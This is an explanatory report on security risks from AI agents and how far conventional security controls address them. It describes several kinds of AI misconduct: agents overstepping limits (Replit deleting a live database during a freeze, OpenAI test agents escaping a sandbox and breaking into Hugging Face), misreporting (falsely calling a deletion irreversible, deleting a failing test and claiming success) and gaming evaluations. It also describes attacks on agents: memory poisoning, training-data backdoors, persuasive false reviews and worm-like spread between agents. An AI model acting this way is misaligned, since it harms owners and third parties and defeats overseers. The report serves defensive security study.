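An agent can go wrong without any injected instruction, for instance when an invoice contains a false account number. Harm can also come from a note the agent saved during an earlier task, the text its model was trained on, or a message from another agent. The nearest conventional counterparts are, in that order, fraud, persistent malware, a compromised software dependency and a computer worm. Security teams respond to all four in much the same way, by inspecting the system for the bad part, quarantining it and restoring a good version. How well this works on an agent depends on how the harm reached it.

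### False content that contains no instruction

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, treat malicious data as a separate category from prompt injection. Malicious data gives the model no command but does harm when the agent uses it, for example when a payment includes a false value. Invented reviews work by persuasion, a form of semantic manipulation. Such manipulation changes what an agent does through the meaning of what it reads and requires no flaw in the code.

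China's state broadcaster, CCTV, demonstrated this for its annual consumer-rights programme in March 2026. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider bought software on a Chinese shopping site at CCTV's request and used it to invent a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, with false specifications, customer reviews and expert endorsements. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several chatbots were recommending it. CGTN (2026), which belongs to the same media group as CCTV, reports that companies pay for this service to promote almost any product.

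*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on altered search results. Luo and Chen saved the top ten results for each of 225 real products, then replaced the main brand with an invented one on some of the pages. When they changed the top three pages, the models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. When they changed only the first page, the most vulnerable models recommended it 27% of the time, but changing a single page further down the list had little effect. Models recommended the invented brand least often in categories such as phones, where they already had information about the real brands, and most often for restaurants.

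### Purchasing agents in a simulated market

A false recommendation matters more if the agent can also pay. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which assistant agents bought for customers and service agents sold for businesses. If a customer wanted a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, for example, the assistant searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one.

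The researchers then put manipulative text in business descriptions. Three tactics came from advertising aimed at people: fake awards and certificates, invented reviews, and scare stories about competitors. For comparison, they also tested two kinds of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by all five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the advertising tactics fairly well. The smaller open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid manipulative businesses more when they claimed fake credentials or popularity, and prompt injection often led these models to send those businesses all their payments.

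Businesses could also gain an advantage without lying. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, so answering quickly could help a business more than improving its price.

These are 2025 models in an invented market, but biased text can still cost a user money. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), biased product descriptions led a shopping agent to spend $49.99 even though it had seen an option for $13.71. Without the biased descriptions, agents usually chose a product priced close to the cheapest.

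### Invented hazards and command filters

Better models may not solve the problem, despite Sonnet 4.5's resistance. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) found a tactic that exploits a model's caution. They added fake reviews to pages about travel services such as taxis and diving centres. The reviews reported a safety hazard at the real businesses and recommended a fictitious competitor, but contained no instruction to the agent.

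The table shows how often agents recommended the competitor. The last two columns give the unfiltered rate multiplied by the share of planted texts that each commercial filter let through.

| Planted text | No filter | Behind ProtectAI's filter | Behind Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented safety hazard | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Injected instruction | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| Invented ethical misconduct | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

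The filters look for commands, and these reviews contain none. Accusations of misconduct worked little better than simple praise for the competitor, so the agents weren't responding to just any criticism. The agents usually ruled out the genuine businesses as unsafe and chose from what was left. On a page of 120 reviews, four fake ones succeeded about as often as 32.

Most of the models in the main experiment were small and inexpensive, and the most resistant, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the competitor in 22.5% of cases. But the attack also worked on finished products. Microsoft Edge's Copilot recommended the fictitious business in all 20 trials on a live web page.

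In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. Defences that kept the success rate of injected instructions below 1% let through up to 50% of attacks that passed off false data as trusted data.

### Where the comparison with fraud ends

Agents often don't check surprising claims, even though fraud investigators expect a careful person to do so. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave agents questions about invented worlds and a search engine with thousands of articles. Putting one false article at the top of the first results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model could still read all the true articles, but it made hardly any more searches than before. The accuracy of people using the same search engine fell only from 98% to 93%. The human sample was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain,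 and it may have changed because the models date from 2025.

Some conventional fraud controls work unchanged for AI agents. A company can keep a list of suppliers' account numbers, phone a supplier before accepting a change, and have a program outside the model reject any payment to an account that is not on the list, however convincing the invoice is.

No such list exists for restaurant quality. Zendel and colleagues told agents to find independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds, which cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. The agents still mentioned the hazard but no longer acted on it. Luo and Chen had much less success with broader defences. A general instruction to be sceptical made the closed models 24 percentage points worse on average, and filters that required agreement suppressed over half the legitimate recommendations.

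The narrower rule probably did better because it targets the one step the attack depends on. However, the attackers in that test did not know about the rule, and a real attacker could plant several reports that seem to support each other. The rule also delays action on a true warning when only one customer has noticed the danger.

After an incident, investigators can inspect the pages the agent read, block the false source, reverse the payment and run the task again. They need saved copies of those pages, because the attacker may have changed the originals. The agent itself needs repair only if it also saved the false claim.

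### SpAIware

Many assistants save notes for later conversations, such as a user's job or preferred suppliers. In 2024, a researcher showed how an outsider could use this feature to spy on users of ChatGPT's macOS app. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes what happened:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contained an injected instruction.
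2. ChatGPT saved a harmful instruction to its memory.
3. In every later conversation, the app leaked the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers to the attacker through the address of an invisible image, the same route as in EchoLeak.

In May 2024, the researcher reported that web pages could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. The researcher demonstrated the continuous leak in June, and OpenAI fixed the image route it used in September. That fix removed the conventional part of the attack, but web pages could still plant memories.

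The security company Radware has since achieved a similar result with *ZombieAgent*. A shared file planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each question.

Companies also use the technique for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts contained instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The count includes attempts whether or not they worked.

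### Poisoned memory and persistent malware

Malware often survives a restart by adding itself to the programs that run when a computer starts, as the script in the second Semantic Kernel attack did. A poisoned memory similarly survives the end of a conversation. In both cases, closing the attacker's original way in does not remove what they left behind.

An agent's memory is harder to inspect than a startup folder because a harmful entry can look like an ordinary preference. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. An administrator who read the saved entry would see nothing suspicious.

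Chen and colleagues tested 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful result in 50.3%. When asked to clean up, the agents removed the bad entry and kept all the good ones in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Changing the memory system altered the repair rate by up to 41.3 percentage points but the attack's success rate by at most 16.1. An organisation's choice of memory system may therefore matter more for repairing the damage than for preventing it.

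Defenders can check entries when the agent saves them, but this protection has limits. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a defence on Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The defence substantially reduced the planting of memories but gave limited protection against those already planted. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checking entries as they are saved is much less effective when an attack combines several entries or stays dormant until a particular situation arises.

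Watching the agent's behaviour has a different weakness. In tests reported in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), an agent that read its memory just before sending a message was often leaking data. But an uncompromised agent also reads its memory before sending messages, so an alarm based on this pattern would often be false.

Restoring an earlier copy is more promising. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, planted 30 harmful entries and scored methods on how well they removed these while keeping useful ones. Records of where each entry came from helped most. A content scanner scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing, because it looked for injected commands and leaked secrets rather than plausible falsehoods. Wiping the memory scored zero because it also removed every useful entry. The same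 team designed the format and the test, but the result fits ordinary experience with backups.

A defender should therefore record the source and date of every memory entry, quarantine entries from a suspect source, and keep copies from before the attack. Inspecting the list of saved memories may not be enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes research in which poison also entered when an agent summarized a long conversation or turned a past task into a reusable procedure.

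A conventional security principle also applies to prevention. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats ChatGPT's memory as trusted storage that outside text should never have been able to change. But users often want an agent to remember something from a document, so blocking all memories that come from outside text would disable part of the feature.

### A model with a backdoor

An agent's model is a dependency, meaning software from somebody else that the agent relies on. An attacker can put a backdoor in the model by poisoning its training data instead of planting malicious code.

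In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to find out how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough to make the backdoor work at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

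Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the data would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, but the 250 documents made up only 0.00016%. If the pattern continues, larger models will be no harder to poison, even though they are trained on far more text.

Gibberish is easy to measure but much less dangerous than a hidden command to send files. The researchers also produced a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and one that made Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language backdoor. The researchers did not test agents with tools or much larger models, or check whether the documents would get past a developer's data filters.

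Kim and colleagues consider model poisoning severe but less practical, because they class it as an attack by someone with access to the agent's internals. The 2025 result makes poisoning through public web pages look more practical, because an attacker may need to publish only a few hundred documents. The attacker would still have to get those documents into a training set and wait for somebody to build an agent on the trained model.

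A reviewer can check a suspect software library by reading the code and comparing it with the previous version. Reviewers often miss harmful lines, but once somebody finds them, a developer can remove them and test the result. Developers cannot check or repair model weights, the file of learned numbers, in this way. Hayum and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour is distributed across its parameters, with no chain of cause and effect to inspect, and that even after retraining it is hard to confirm that a vulnerability has gone.

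A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the weights since their publisher released them, but not that the training data was clean. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. In the language experiment, the model usually behaved normally even when given a phrase that closely resembled the trigger.

A defender can quarantine a backdoored model without finding the backdoor. The design in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats every model as untrusted, so its controls outside the model also apply to one with a backdoor. To restore service, an organisation can switch to another model, but an earlier version from the same developer may have been trained on the same poisoned pages.

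### Spread from one agent to another

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. Among agents, the copied material can be text. When one agent's output becomes another's input, a hijacked agent can pass on the instruction that hijacked it.

The best-known demonstration is Agent Smith, a 2024 simulation. As Hayum and colleagues describe it, the researchers placed an attack in the memory of one agent among a million and let the agents talk in random pairs. The attack reached every agent after 27 to 31 rounds. That is almost as fast as conversations in pairs allow, since the number of compromised agents can at most double each round and would take 20 rounds to reach a million.

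Real networks are less uniform than the simulated one, since their agents run on different models, have different jobs and don't talk to random partners. In March 2026, Hayum and colleagues were still asking CAISI to study how such attacks spread under realistic conditions. The simulation shows that rapid spread is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how fast an attack would spread among a company's own agents.

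An outbreak grows only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Suppose a compromised agent sends 50 messages before somebody disconnects it. If 1% of them succeed, it compromises an average of 0.5 other agents and the outbreak dies out, but if 10% succeed, it compromises five and the outbreak grows. A model that resists 99% of attacks may therefore stop an outbreak even though a persistent attacker could hijack any single copy. But the success rate could be much higher than 1%, because the attack text has already worked on at least one agent. In Gray Swan's competition, successful attacks often worked again.

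Conventional defences against worms include patching the flaw, scanning for the worm's code and disconnecting infected machines. Disconnection works for agents too, and limits on how many messages an agent can send would slow an outbreak. Patching works less well because the worm's text travels through the ordinary messages the agents need for their work. A scanner may miss the text if an agent rewords it before passing it on.

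Hayum and colleagues warn that a compromised agent can leave instructions for other agents in shared memory, so responders would have to inspect that memory as well as messages. Responders could then restart every affected agent with a clean context window and an earlier copy of its memory. If they missed one poisoned entry, the outbreak could begin again, just as a worm can return from one uncleaned computer.

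### The three questions applied to each route

Only false content that an organisation can check against a reliable record reduces fully to conventional security. The rest reduces partly:

| Route and counterpart | Does the cause have a conventional name? | Is the established control as reliable? | Do established incident procedures work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content; fraud | Yes | Yes for account numbers and similar facts; no for reviews | Mostly, if the organisation saved what the agent read |
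| Poisoned memory; persistent malware | Partly: untrusted data enters trusted storage, but through a model's reading of text | No for scanning; better for restoring earlier copies | Partly, if every entry has a recorded source and date |
| Backdoored model; compromised dependency | Yes, a supply-chain compromise | No for review; yes for blocking actions that a policy forbids | Mostly no: responders can replace the model but may never find the backdoor |
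| Spread between agents; computer worm | Partly: the spread is familiar, but the agents may have no flaw to patch | Yes for disconnection; no for patching and scanning | Partly: responders can isolate and restart agents but can't make them immune |

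## What if the agent causes harm with no attacker involved?

False invoices, poisoned memories and backdoors all involve an attacker, but an agent can also damage its owner's systems, or a stranger's, when every instruction is genuine and nobody has tampered with anything. NIST gives the example of specification gaming, where an agent satisfies a goal as written but defeats its purpose.

### Specification gaming

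In a well-known early case, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles and collect the same targets over and over. It scored well but never finished the race.

Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* why this keeps happening. Developers can't directly measure what they want from a model, so they train it on something they can measure, such as whether code passes a set of tests. The model learns whatever scores well, so if a shortcut succeeds during training, the model becomes more likely to take it. Researchers often call this reward hacking or cheating.

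A boat going in circles harms nobody, but an agent with credentials has more shortcuts available, and some of them involve systems that other people depend on. The agent that disables security updates to maximise a server's uptime is using a permission it has, so the change looks like authorised maintenance even though it leaves the server open to attack.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by running 20 models through 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files so that programmers don't have to generate them again. The agent deleted a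 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
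| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. The rates also depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose, and a company's tasks may lead to harmful actions more or less often.

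Agents also cheat in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of overstating success, and about 2% a severe case of evading oversight. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted one it couldn't convert and reported the job complete. Others merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, which matters for security because many companies rely on review before merging to keep out faulty or malicious code.

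### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded the business community SaaStr. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

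The agent told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Replit did recover the data. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive responded publicly, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

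The agent deleted the database even though Lemkin had forbidden it. This doesn't look like specification gaming, because the deletion did not satisfy even the letter of his request. But the freeze was only an instruction in the context window, and the agent's account could still delete live data. If the freeze had withdrawn that permission, the agent could not have deleted the database, whatever the model produced.

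Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that users have since posted about agents. Of these, 622 involve destructive actions and 121 describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, an AI model sorted them, and people are more likely to post when an agent loses their data than when nothing goes wrong. The collection shows what kinds of harm users report, but not how often agents cause them.

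### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

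Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement that July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left out the classifiers its products use to block dangerous activity, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate environments that exchanged discoveries on a message board they had improvised. Almost all the tasks they discussed there came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the grader also checked how an agent found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include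 it, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and used exposed credentials for accounts on other services. They could read 956 stored secrets within OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

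OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its test environments and restricted their internet access. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also rewarding the models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

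The reduced safeguards make the incident a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. But Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British evaluation found agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions online.

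### Is an agent like a dishonest employee?

Security teams already defend against insiders, meaning employees and contractors who misuse their legitimate access. An agent, like an insider, holds valid credentials, so a login check stops neither. Both may also know the system well. A coding agent may have read the source code, documentation and staff messages, and could know where the backups are. Controls that limit or record an insider's access, such as least privilege, separation of duties and alerts about unusual downloads, therefore apply quite well to agents too.

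Other parts of an insider-threat programme depend on the insider being human. Investigators look for a motive, such as debt, resentment or contact with a competitor. OpenAI's agents had no such motive. The company described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, so the warning sign would have been unusual persistence at an assigned task, a trait employers often value.

Deterrence is also weaker for agents than for employees, most of whom don't want to lose their job or go to prison. Threats do have some effect on agents. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when warned. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching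 the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

Nobody can prosecute an agent, so legal authorities look to the people and companies behind it. When an employee steals from a third party, the employer can at least blame a person who broke its rules. After the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents.

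Developers can vet a model in one way that employers can't vet a job applicant, by putting it through thousands of trial situations. But a model that does well in these trials may not behave as well when the work gets harder. Rogero cites a benchmark in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on more difficult versions. Questioning the model doesn't help much either. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. All five cheated, and according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when asked.

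The largest difference from human employees is that a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and every copy has the same tendencies. When one employee is dishonest, the others usually don't share that tendency. If the company's tasks tempted agents to cheat as much as Gray Swan's scenarios do, 1,000 tasks a day would produce about 8 cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The copies won't all behave alike, because their contexts differ. For example, some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to take part.

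Shared tendencies also weaken separation of duties if one copy reviews another's work. Cheating can spread between agents too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because rejecting a cheat is not enough to stop it spreading, a company should also remove it from any record that other agents can read, as it would a poisoned memory.

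### Does it matter why the agent did it?

A defender of the conventional view can accept all these differences and still argue that they don't change the defense. If a company's policy forbids deleting the live database, the reference monitor blocks the request whether it comes from a thief with the agent's token, an agent hijacked by an email, an agent gaming its goal, or an agent that has misunderstood its user. The company needs to decide which acts to forbid, but it doesn't need to know why an agent might attempt them.

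The best argument for treating agent risks as conventional ones is that conventional controls, which would have saved Lemkin's database, also protect against causes of harm that nobody has discovered yet.

The argument assumes that the enforcement holds. OpenAI's rules also barred its agents from the internet, but the agents found unknown flaws in the software that enforced those rules. Rogero describes a milder case, in which developers at Qwen, a Chinese AI project, blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub and agents tried other commands instead. Unlike an employee who makes a careless mistake, an agent trying to finish a task may look for a way around the control that stopped it. The agent's reasons therefore still matter when a company decides how strong its enforcement has to be. Security engineers' answer is to build the enforcement as if the agent were an attacker.

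What remains is harm that the policy permits. A stricter rule can usually prevent a known example, but often at the expense of legitimate work:

| Harmful act | Rule that would block it | Useful work the rule would also block |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live database during a code freeze | No changes to live data during a freeze | Very little |
| Deleting another team's file from a shared cache | No deleting other teams' files | Clearing out files that those teams no longer need |
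| Disabling security updates to avoid restarts | No changes to update settings | Postponing an update that is known to crash the server |
| Deleting a test that fails | No deleting tests | Removing tests for a feature that no longer exists |

More refined rules could, for instance, let the agent delete any cached file that no team has opened for a month. But a rule is itself a specification, so an agent can also follow its wording while defeating its purpose. An agent forbidden to delete a failing test might rewrite the test so that it always passes. Forbidding all edits to tests would prevent this, but the agent's task in Zhang's example was to edit them.

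### Which of these harms reduce to conventional ones?

The Replit deletion reduces fully to a conventional security problem. It happened because an account had more access than the job required. Separating live data from development data prevents a repeat regardless of the model, and a rollback restored what was lost. The agent's false statement that no rollback was possible could have delayed the recovery, but an administrator could have checked the documentation instead of relying on the agent.

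For Hugging Face, the July intrusion also reduces fully to conventional security. The intruders used exposed credentials and software flaws, and the company responded as it would have to human attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its credentials. For OpenAI, the incident reduces only partly. The flaws in how it isolated the models were conventional, and so was much of the repair. But patching those flaws did not remove the models' tendency to cheat, which training had probably strengthened, and no security team has an established procedure for correcting that tendency.

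The deletion from the build cache hardly reduces to conventional security at all. The agent had permission to delete files and a genuine instruction to free up space, so there was no conventional security flaw. A monitor could have stopped the deletion only if somebody had thought of a suitable rule beforehand. The other team can regenerate its file once it notices the loss, but in the logs, the deletion would look like an authorised agent doing the job it was given.

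## How much can established security engineering prevent?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce the security policy in software outside it, so that the controls work regardless of why the agent acts. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can extend it. The enforcement software must also withstand attacks from the model.

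The paper has a limited goal and doesn't try to stop models from hallucinating or deceiving. A policy that lets agents delete any cached file also would not have protected the one that another team was still using.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

As evidence, the paper examines eleven attacks on real products, including the Copilot link, the Claude Code leak and SpAIware, and marks which of five security principles each attack violated.

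| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: sensitive data must not reach untrusted places | 11 | A GitHub issue led OpenAI's Operator agent to copy a user's personal details from another site into the attacker's page |
| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, a programming agent, could open any port on its machine to the internet, and an attacker used this to expose all its files |
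| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without removing hidden control codes |
| Tamper resistance: attackers can't alter the enforcement software or its settings | 2 | Amp, another programming agent, edited its own settings file to approve malicious commands |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page persuaded an agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal |

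None of the eleven attacks in the table called for a new principle, which gives the conventional view some support. But the table can't show what share of attacks the principles would prevent, because the researchers chose the cases themselves and classified them already knowing how each attack had worked. Ten of the eleven come from the blog Embrace The Red, which is also one of the paper's listed affiliations. A fairer test would include attacks from other sources, as well as ordinary tasks that the same controls might block.

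The classification is also loose. The last example in the table concerns an agent's error rather than a person's. The paper's text lists one more principle for SpAIware, and two more for an attack on the code editor Cursor, than its table does. Every attack violated secure information flow, so that principle doesn't help much to distinguish the cases.

Several of the paper's proposed defences don't fully exist yet. For the Operator attack, the paper rejects asking the user to confirm every page the agent visits, since few users have the patience or expertise. It recommends sandboxing or information-flow control instead, but says that building either for such models is an open problem.

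### Sandboxes for agents

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and commands a program can reach. To sandbox a programming agent, an administrator might run its tools under a separate account, give that account access only to the project's folder, and send all its network traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to a short list of sites. The rules have to be stored where the agent can't change them, and Amp's mistake was storing them where it could.

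Agents often lack even these protections. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw and three similar personal agents, two of which had security as a main purpose. Several of the agents' protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so the file controls were not separate from the part that processed hostile content. Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-known operating-system techniques would mitigate many of the flaws, although some of the agents' capabilities are insecure by design.

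A sandbox would have stopped the Claude Code leak if its proxy had also covered DNS lookups. It protects much less when the agent is supposed to send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can put sensitive data in a plausible message. Preventing this requires controlling what happens to data after the agent reads it.

### How labels block an email

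Suppose Ana, the finance director, wants a better price from a supplier. She asks the assistant to read a confidential file listing what the company pays each supplier, check this supplier's public web page, and email Carla, the supplier's sales manager, to ask for a discount. The page contains a hidden instruction to include the whole file in any email. If the assistant follows the instruction, Carla learns what her competitors charge.

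Information-flow control can prevent this without detecting the instruction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Here the web page is untrusted and public, while the price file is trusted and only Ana and Ben may read it.

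When a model works from several pieces of data, the software usually can't tell which of them affected the output. It therefore gives the output the most restrictive combination of their labels, known as the join and written ⊔:

- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- {Ana, Ben} ⊔ {everyone} = {Ana, Ben} ∩ {everyone} = {Ana, Ben}

One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use a policy under which an agent may send a message if either of two conditions holds. The decision to send it came from a trusted context, or every recipient may read the data in it. Applied to Ana's request, the policy gives these results:

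| What the context window contains | Integrity | Who may read it | Email to Carla | Email to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Everyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| The request and the price file | Trusted | Ana and Ben | Allowed | Allowed |
| The request, the file and the web page | Untrusted | Ana and Ben | Blocked | Allowed |

In the second row, the assistant may write to Carla because only Ana could have caused the email, and she is entitled to share her own company's prices. After the assistant reads the web page, the page might have caused the email, so the policy blocks it. The policy still allows an email to Ben because he may read the file anyway. The page could make that email misleading but couldn't use it to leak the file to someone outside.

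The same labels would block the email to Carla even if the page were harmless. The control is reliable because no clever wording can change the labels, but it also stops safe work.

Even when data is labeled correctly, a little information can leak. Costa and colleagues guarantee that secret data won't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to see it, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses. Preventing that too would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

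### When labels only accumulate

Suppose Ana now asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar. The meeting has nothing to do with the supplier, but the page is still in the context window, so a policy that requires a trusted context for calendar changes blocks the request. Next, the assistant reads a budget that only Ana and her deputy may see. The set of permitted readers becomes {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, deputy} = {Ana}, so the assistant can no longer write to Ben. By the end of the morning, it may be able only to talk to Ana.

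*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Clearing the context window would remove the labels, but also everything the assistant had learned. A better remedy would be to find out which inputs the model had used and drop the labels from the rest.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) attempted this in November with a tool that estimates which inputs affected an output by examining the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. They tested the tool on an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-8B. It removed half of the needless labels, and a policy using the remaining labels still blocked all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack.

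This makes labelling more practical but weakens its guarantee. Xu and colleagues set the tool to miss, on average, at most 5% of the inputs that mattered. That limit holds only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the tool, and an attacker would try to produce cases that don't. The tool also can't remove correct labels, and in the ordinary programs they studied, 86% to 88% of inputs did affect the model's output.

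### CaMeL and FIDES

Another way to stop labels accumulating is to keep untrusted data away from the model that makes decisions. Willison proposed the basic version, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. One model plans and calls tools but doesn't see untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

FIDES, the agent design from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, builds on this pattern. It could handle Ana's request as follows:

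1. The planning model reads the price file, which is trusted.
2. It fetches the supplier's page. The software stores the page in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model for the price on the page. The software accepts only a number as the answer and stores it in a second variable.
4. The planning model writes to Carla, putting the second variable's name where the price belongs. The software fills in the number as it sends the email.

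The planning model's context stays trusted, so the policy allows the email. The supplier can still state a false price, but it can't use a number to instruct the assistant to send the file.

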